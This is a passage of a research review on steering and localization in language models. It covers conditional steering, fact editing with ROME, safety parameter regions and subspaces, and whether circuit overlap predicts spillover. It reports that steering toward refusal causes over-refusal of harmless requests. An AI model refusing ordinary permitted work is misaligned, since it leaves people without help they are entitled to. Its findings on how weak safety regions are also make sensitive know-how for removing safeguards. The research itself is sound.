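Steering results often look as though a model has a few broad dispositions instead of many separate traits. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, a single pattern accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in side effects. It ranged from terse responses to more initiative and deeper explanations. Many vectors with different names mainly moved the model along this range, much as Yap's vectors affected whether the agent asked for help.

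However, the strongest pattern accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation when Ong and colleagues scored ordinary, unsteered replies on the same behaviors. The behaviors move together much more under steering than they normally do, which suggests that the pattern comes partly from how models react to a push, and not only from a disposition that shapes their everyday behavior. About half of the significant side effects also remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed the main pattern.

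Training can also link traits, which is evidence that steering doesn't create all of these links. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that training models to be cooperative also made them more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Many of the links were asymmetric, as they were under steering. But examples of cooperation often show someone agreeing to a request, so contaminated data could explain some of these links too.

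Better extraction can reduce spillover without changing the model's circuitry, as Lowet and Kurzeja's subtraction did for tool use. *Conditional steering* offers another way, by applying the push only when it seems necessary. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a well-known method called CAST, which uses one vector r for the behavior and another, c, for the condition that should trigger it:

x′ = x + αr if cos(x, c) > τ, and x′ = x otherwise.

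If c represents harmful requests, the model should respond to most benign requests as if it were not being steered. Other methods vary the strength of the push, and *GAPS* (2026) sets it separately for each dimension of the activations and each step of the reply.

The benefit depends on the accuracy of the gate. Suppose steering makes a model refuse 20 percent of harmless requests that it would otherwise answer, and the gate mistakenly opens for 5 percent of harmless requests. If the two mistakes are unrelated, the model will refuse only 1 percent. But requests that merely sound dangerous are likely to cause both, so the figure could be close to 5 percent. Lowet and Kurzeja's gate did not prevent over-refusal, but they had trained it to predict documents, not to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

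A gate also doesn't prevent side effects while it is open. If a user asks an agent to fix a program and add spyware to it, the agent should refuse the second task and still do the first one well. Cleaner vectors could help if the side effects come from the data used to compute them. But if the push toward refusal acts through a later mechanism that coding also uses, neither a cleaner vector nor a better gate will separate the two within that reply.

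## Does measured overlap predict what an intervention will do

If shared circuitry determines how far an intervention spreads, developers should be able to predict the spread from a map of the model's circuits before they change anything. The simplest version of this idea did badly in its first careful test, which examined whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps in editing that fact.

### Locating a fact and editing it

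Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. They located each fact with the noise-and-restore method behind ROME. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle, and only 0.001 after the researchers added noise to the building's name. For each group of neighboring MLP blocks that they restored, they calculated

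tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised).

If restoring some blocks brought the probability back to 0.5, for example, their tracing effect would be 0.499/0.922, or 0.54.

Next, they used ROME to make the model give a false answer, editing one layer at a time. If it helps to edit a fact where it is stored, edits should work best in layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between edit success and tracing effect was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

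ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But tracing also explained little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where success varied more. Across these combinations, the choice of layer accounted for an average of 58.5 percent of the variation, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was no more useful when they measured success on paraphrases, which tests reach, or on similar facts that should have stayed the same, which tests spillover.

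The layers that tracing identifies as carrying a fact can differ from the layers where an edit can change it, because the residual stream is a running sum. A model builds up information about a fact over many layers, and a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

Boglioni and colleagues report that research published in 2025 extended the finding to unlearning, which could succeed without targeting the weights that localization methods had picked out. The localization methods could have picked the wrong weights, so Boglioni and colleagues built a testbed that fixes where the information is stored before the model sees the data. Guo and colleagues got better results by targeting the lookup stage, which also suggests that the localization method matters.

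Knowing where a model computes something also does not reliably predict whether steering there will work. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined sign errors in mathematics in five models. Every model determined whether to write a plus or minus sign in identifiable late layers, along a single direction, but the success rate of the same intervention at those layers ranged from 4 to 93 percent. In some cases, several parts of the model wrote the sign redundantly, or other layers restored it after the intervention. The direction also represented the minus sign itself, not the fact that it was wrong.

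Localization can still help in some models. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports an attempt to correct the failures of AI agents. In a Qwen model, training only 3.3 million weights in the layers that caused the failures worked nearly as well as training 15 million weights, and did less damage to the model's existing abilities. The researchers wrote down two rules for predicting which models would benefit. One was based on how entangled the relevant direction was with style, and the other on the depth of the causal layers. Both rules failed when the researchers tested them on new model families.

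### A small trial push

Developers may learn more from testing a weak version of an intervention than from a map of the model's circuitry. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) steered small models on questions from nine datasets. They computed a separate steering direction for each question and measured its effect on the target answer, on closely related questions and on unrelated abilities. They counted an effect only if it was larger than 95 percent of the effects of random directions.

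They then tried to use several kinds of evidence to predict the effects of strong pushes. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions for Qwen3-1.7B. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. "Basic information" includes the model's original confidence, the layer and the type of direction. "Localization" covers measures such as how well the direction separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Effect of a strong push | Basic information | With localization added | With a weak push also added |
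|---|---|---|---|
| Target answer changes | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Related questions suffer | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated abilities suffer | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.82 |

The weak push predicted side effects well, but localization was almost no help. The pattern was similar in two other models. In a small trial, a program used these forecasts to choose how strongly to push the model or to leave it alone. When the goal was to suppress an answer, the program cut damage to related questions from 6.0 to 1.8 percent of cases. It left the model alone 45 percent of the time.

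This may be a harsh test of localization, because most of the directions hardly worked. In the main experiment, the best type of direction changed the target answer in 13.1 percent of cases, compared with 9.5 percent for random directions. The researchers also measured changes in the model's preference between two answers, and found that steering did not reliably correct the text the model wrote. The weak push was tested on the same questions as the strong one, so it can't reveal damage to untested abilities.

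### Do different datasets find the same safety region?

Some researchers have tried to find a *safety region*, a set of weights responsible for safe behavior, so that developers can protect it during later training. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that a real safety region should meet three conditions. Changing it should change how safely the model behaves, the change should not affect the model's other abilities, and researchers should find the same region when they use different safety datasets. Earlier work had partly tested the first two conditions but not the third.

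The paper applies four published methods to ten datasets of harmful requests. For each method, it divides the number of units found with all ten datasets by the number found with at least one. It also uses ordinary requests to find the units needed for general ability, removes those from every region and measures the overlap again. The ranges in the table come from different cutoffs for how many weights to include.

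| Method | Units | Model | Overlap | Overlap without general-ability units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weights | Llama-2-7B | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Wanda | Weights | Llama-2-7B | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | Llama-2-7B | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| NLSR | Small set of added weights | Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR | Small set of added weights | Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The fourth method looks for whole layers, and Li, Su and colleagues could not get it to identify a consistent set.

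They describe the overlap as low to moderate, but a ten-way comparison is strict. Suppose each of ten regions contains 100 weights, of which 70 are common to all ten and 30 appear in no other region. Any two regions have a Jaccard index of 70/130, or 0.54, while the ten-way figure is 70/370, or 0.19. Ten random sets of 1 percent of a model's weights would have practically no weights in common. SNIP's regions are that size, so its figure of 0.29 is good evidence of a common core, although the regions clearly differ outside it.

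The drop in overlap after removing general-ability units is more worrying for protecting safety alone, because it means much of the overlap consisted of units that ordinary requests also need. The remaining regions depended partly on the datasets' subject matter. When each dataset covered a single kind of harm, datasets with more similar content produced more similar regions under SNIP and Wanda (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77), but only slightly more similar regions under SafeNeuron.

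Li, Su and colleagues did not measure whether low overlap makes a safety intervention less effective. Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that it does not necessarily do so, because the effect of their pruning carried over from one kind of harm to others.

### Does safety have its own subspace?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions in weight space instead of individual weights. They subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its safety-trained version and found the directions in which training had changed the model most. They then trained the safety-trained model further on mathematics, on harmful answers or on a mixture. Keeping only the part of the new weight changes that lay along these directions preserved more of the training's effect than keeping an equal part along random ones. This was true for both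 useful and harmful training, which suggests that the directions are not specific to safety.

Training Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of four parts mathematics to one part harmful answers raised its mathematics accuracy from 74 to 81 percent and its harm score from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale of 1 to 5. Removing the supposed safety directions from the update reduced both increases. It lowered mathematics accuracy more than removing random directions did, and did not reduce harm any faster.

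Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates with

overlap = ‖QᵥᵀQ_w‖² / min(k_v, k_w),

where the columns of Qᵥ and Q_w are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, k_v and k_w are their numbers of dimensions, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For two single directions, this is the squared cosine, so lines at 60 degrees score 0.25. Harmful training overlapped more with mathematics training than with the original safety training. Activations gave a similar picture, as two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with mathematics prompts.

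These comparisons cover only the largest changes and the most variable activations, so they could miss a safety mechanism as small as the refusal direction or the few weights that Orgad and colleagues pruned. The results are therefore strong evidence against defenses that protect or remove a large subspace, but weaker evidence that safety can't be separated at all.

### Overlap and arithmetic in four formats

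Arithmetic provides better evidence that overlap can be informative. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They used attribution patching to find the top 1 percent of neurons for each format, then measured how much each word format's neurons overlapped with those for digits.

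| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with digits | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of only about 0.005. The link between overlap and accuracy also appeared within models, so it may not be just a result of more capable models having more of both. A model was more likely to answer a problem correctly when it made more use of the digit neurons, with a median correlation of 0.38 in English. The answer was almost always wrong when the model hardly used those neurons, but a model that did use them could still fail for another reason, so this method predicts failure better than success.

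The same number of random neurons from each layer predicted accuracy much less well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the digit neurons were as informative as probes trained on thousands of labeled problems, and sometimes more so. But the model's uncertainty about its next token was about as informative in English and more informative in Spanish and Italian.

De Varda and colleagues predicted the accuracy of an unaltered model, not the effect of an intervention. The equivalent prediction for safety would be that disabling the circuit for one kind of harmful request has little effect on another kind that barely activates it. For that prediction to hold, the second kind would also need a working circuit of its own, which most of the Italian sums lacked.

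### Carrying one set of heads to new tasks

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested transfer more directly by choosing attention heads on one task and ablating the same heads on others. They gave Pythia-410M, a small model, prompts containing long strings of the letters B and C and had it choose between the words "various" and "successful". Neither word was correct, but the model's preference shifted with the number of Bs. The researchers looked for a set of at most 12 heads that caused this shift.

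They then replaced the two words with other pairs. The table compares the original heads with heads selected again for each new pair.

| New pair of answers | Overlap between original and new heads | Shift removed by original heads | Shift removed by new heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 0.61 | 77% | 81% |
| A / B | 0.39 | 70% | 86% |
| cat / dog | 0.24 | 38% | 64% |

The original heads worked less well as the overlap fell, as we would expect if overlap helps predict an intervention's effect. But three pairs are far too few to establish a rule.

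Transfer to ordinary language was partial. The model read 16 short reports on a question such as whether an item was open or closed, then said whether more of them supported one state than the other. It was right 77.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ablating eight heads selected only on letter strings with yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and ablating heads selected on the language task itself lowered it by 15.2. The letter-string heads might process evidence, or they might only help the model say "yes" or "no".

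Their effect persisted when the final cue was reworded, but not under every rearrangement of the letters. In a wider scan of 1,024 combinations of answer pairs and letter orders, a fixed set of heads passed a strict test of transfer in only 6 percent. There may still have been some transfer in most of the others.

### Overlap and damage from further training

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of whether overlap predicts spillover. The researchers trained small models on one task, such as translation, and measured the damage to another, such as judging whether a review is positive. Across 24 pairs of tasks, greater overlap in important components correlated with greater damage. Freezing the shared components during training prevented some of the damage, which suggests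 that they helped cause it. However, the researchers identified the important components in models they had already trained, so the overlap explains the damage only after the fact.

The prediction also depends on which kind of overlap is measured. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) found that reinforcement learning in different domains changed largely separate neurons, even though the domains used many of the same neurons when the model ran. Mathematics and question answering had the highest overlap in active neurons, at 0.515, and later training on question answering hurt performance in mathematics more than in any other domain. A developer who compared only the changed neurons would have expected little interference.

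No single overlap value separates safe interventions from risky ones. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the circuits for two versions of one task had an overlap of 0.46, but the circuit from one version reproduced only 39 percent of the model's behavior on the other, whose own circuit reproduced 93 percent. In *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026), tasks such as counting through months and weekdays had a median overlap of only 0.122, yet activations from one task could still partly repair another. The first paper measured overlap in connections and the second in neurons, so a developer could not apply a threshold from one to the other.

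### What a convincing forecast would need

For a convincing forecast, researchers would measure overlap and write down the predicted effects before intervening. They would then measure both reach and spillover on tasks they had not used to find the circuits. Ying and colleagues' weighted cosine fails this requirement because it needs a probe already trained on the test domain.

The researchers would also have to compare the circuit with random sets of the same size and repeat the test with more than one attribution method. Li and Subramani found that two methods can identify quite different circuits for the same task, so a forecast might depend on the choice of method. Finally, they would have to check whether the effects last through further training. Li, Su and colleagues note that earlier studies reached conflicting results on whether freezing a safety region keeps a model safe during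 further training.

| Study | Map made before the change | Effects measured on new material | Matched random sets | Several methods of localization | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Yes | Reach and spillover | No | Yes | No |
| Jing and colleagues | Yes | Reach and spillover | Yes | Yes | No |
| Li, Su and colleagues | No change made | None | No | Yes | No |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Yes | Harm and mathematics | Yes | No | Yes |
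| de Varda and colleagues | No lasting change made | Accuracy only | Yes | Partly | No |
| Li, Khargonekar and Shen | Yes | Reach | Yes | Partly | No |
| Li, Sen and colleagues | No | Spillover | Yes | No | No |

No study meets every requirement. Only two made a map in advance and then measured both reach and spillover, and both found the map nearly useless. But neither measured how much two behaviors overlap, so the claim that measured overlap predicts an intervention's effects remains largely untested for safety interventions.

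Orgad and colleagues' five kinds of harm would suit such a test. Pruning for one harm and measuring another, such as pruning for malware and measuring hate speech, gives 20 ordered pairs. Researchers could measure overlap for all 20, use half the pairs to learn how overlap relates to the loss of harmful ability, and predict the loss in the rest before pruning. They could do the same for benign abilities close to each harm, such as debugging and financial advice, and see whether overlap predicts the results better than a small trial pruning does.
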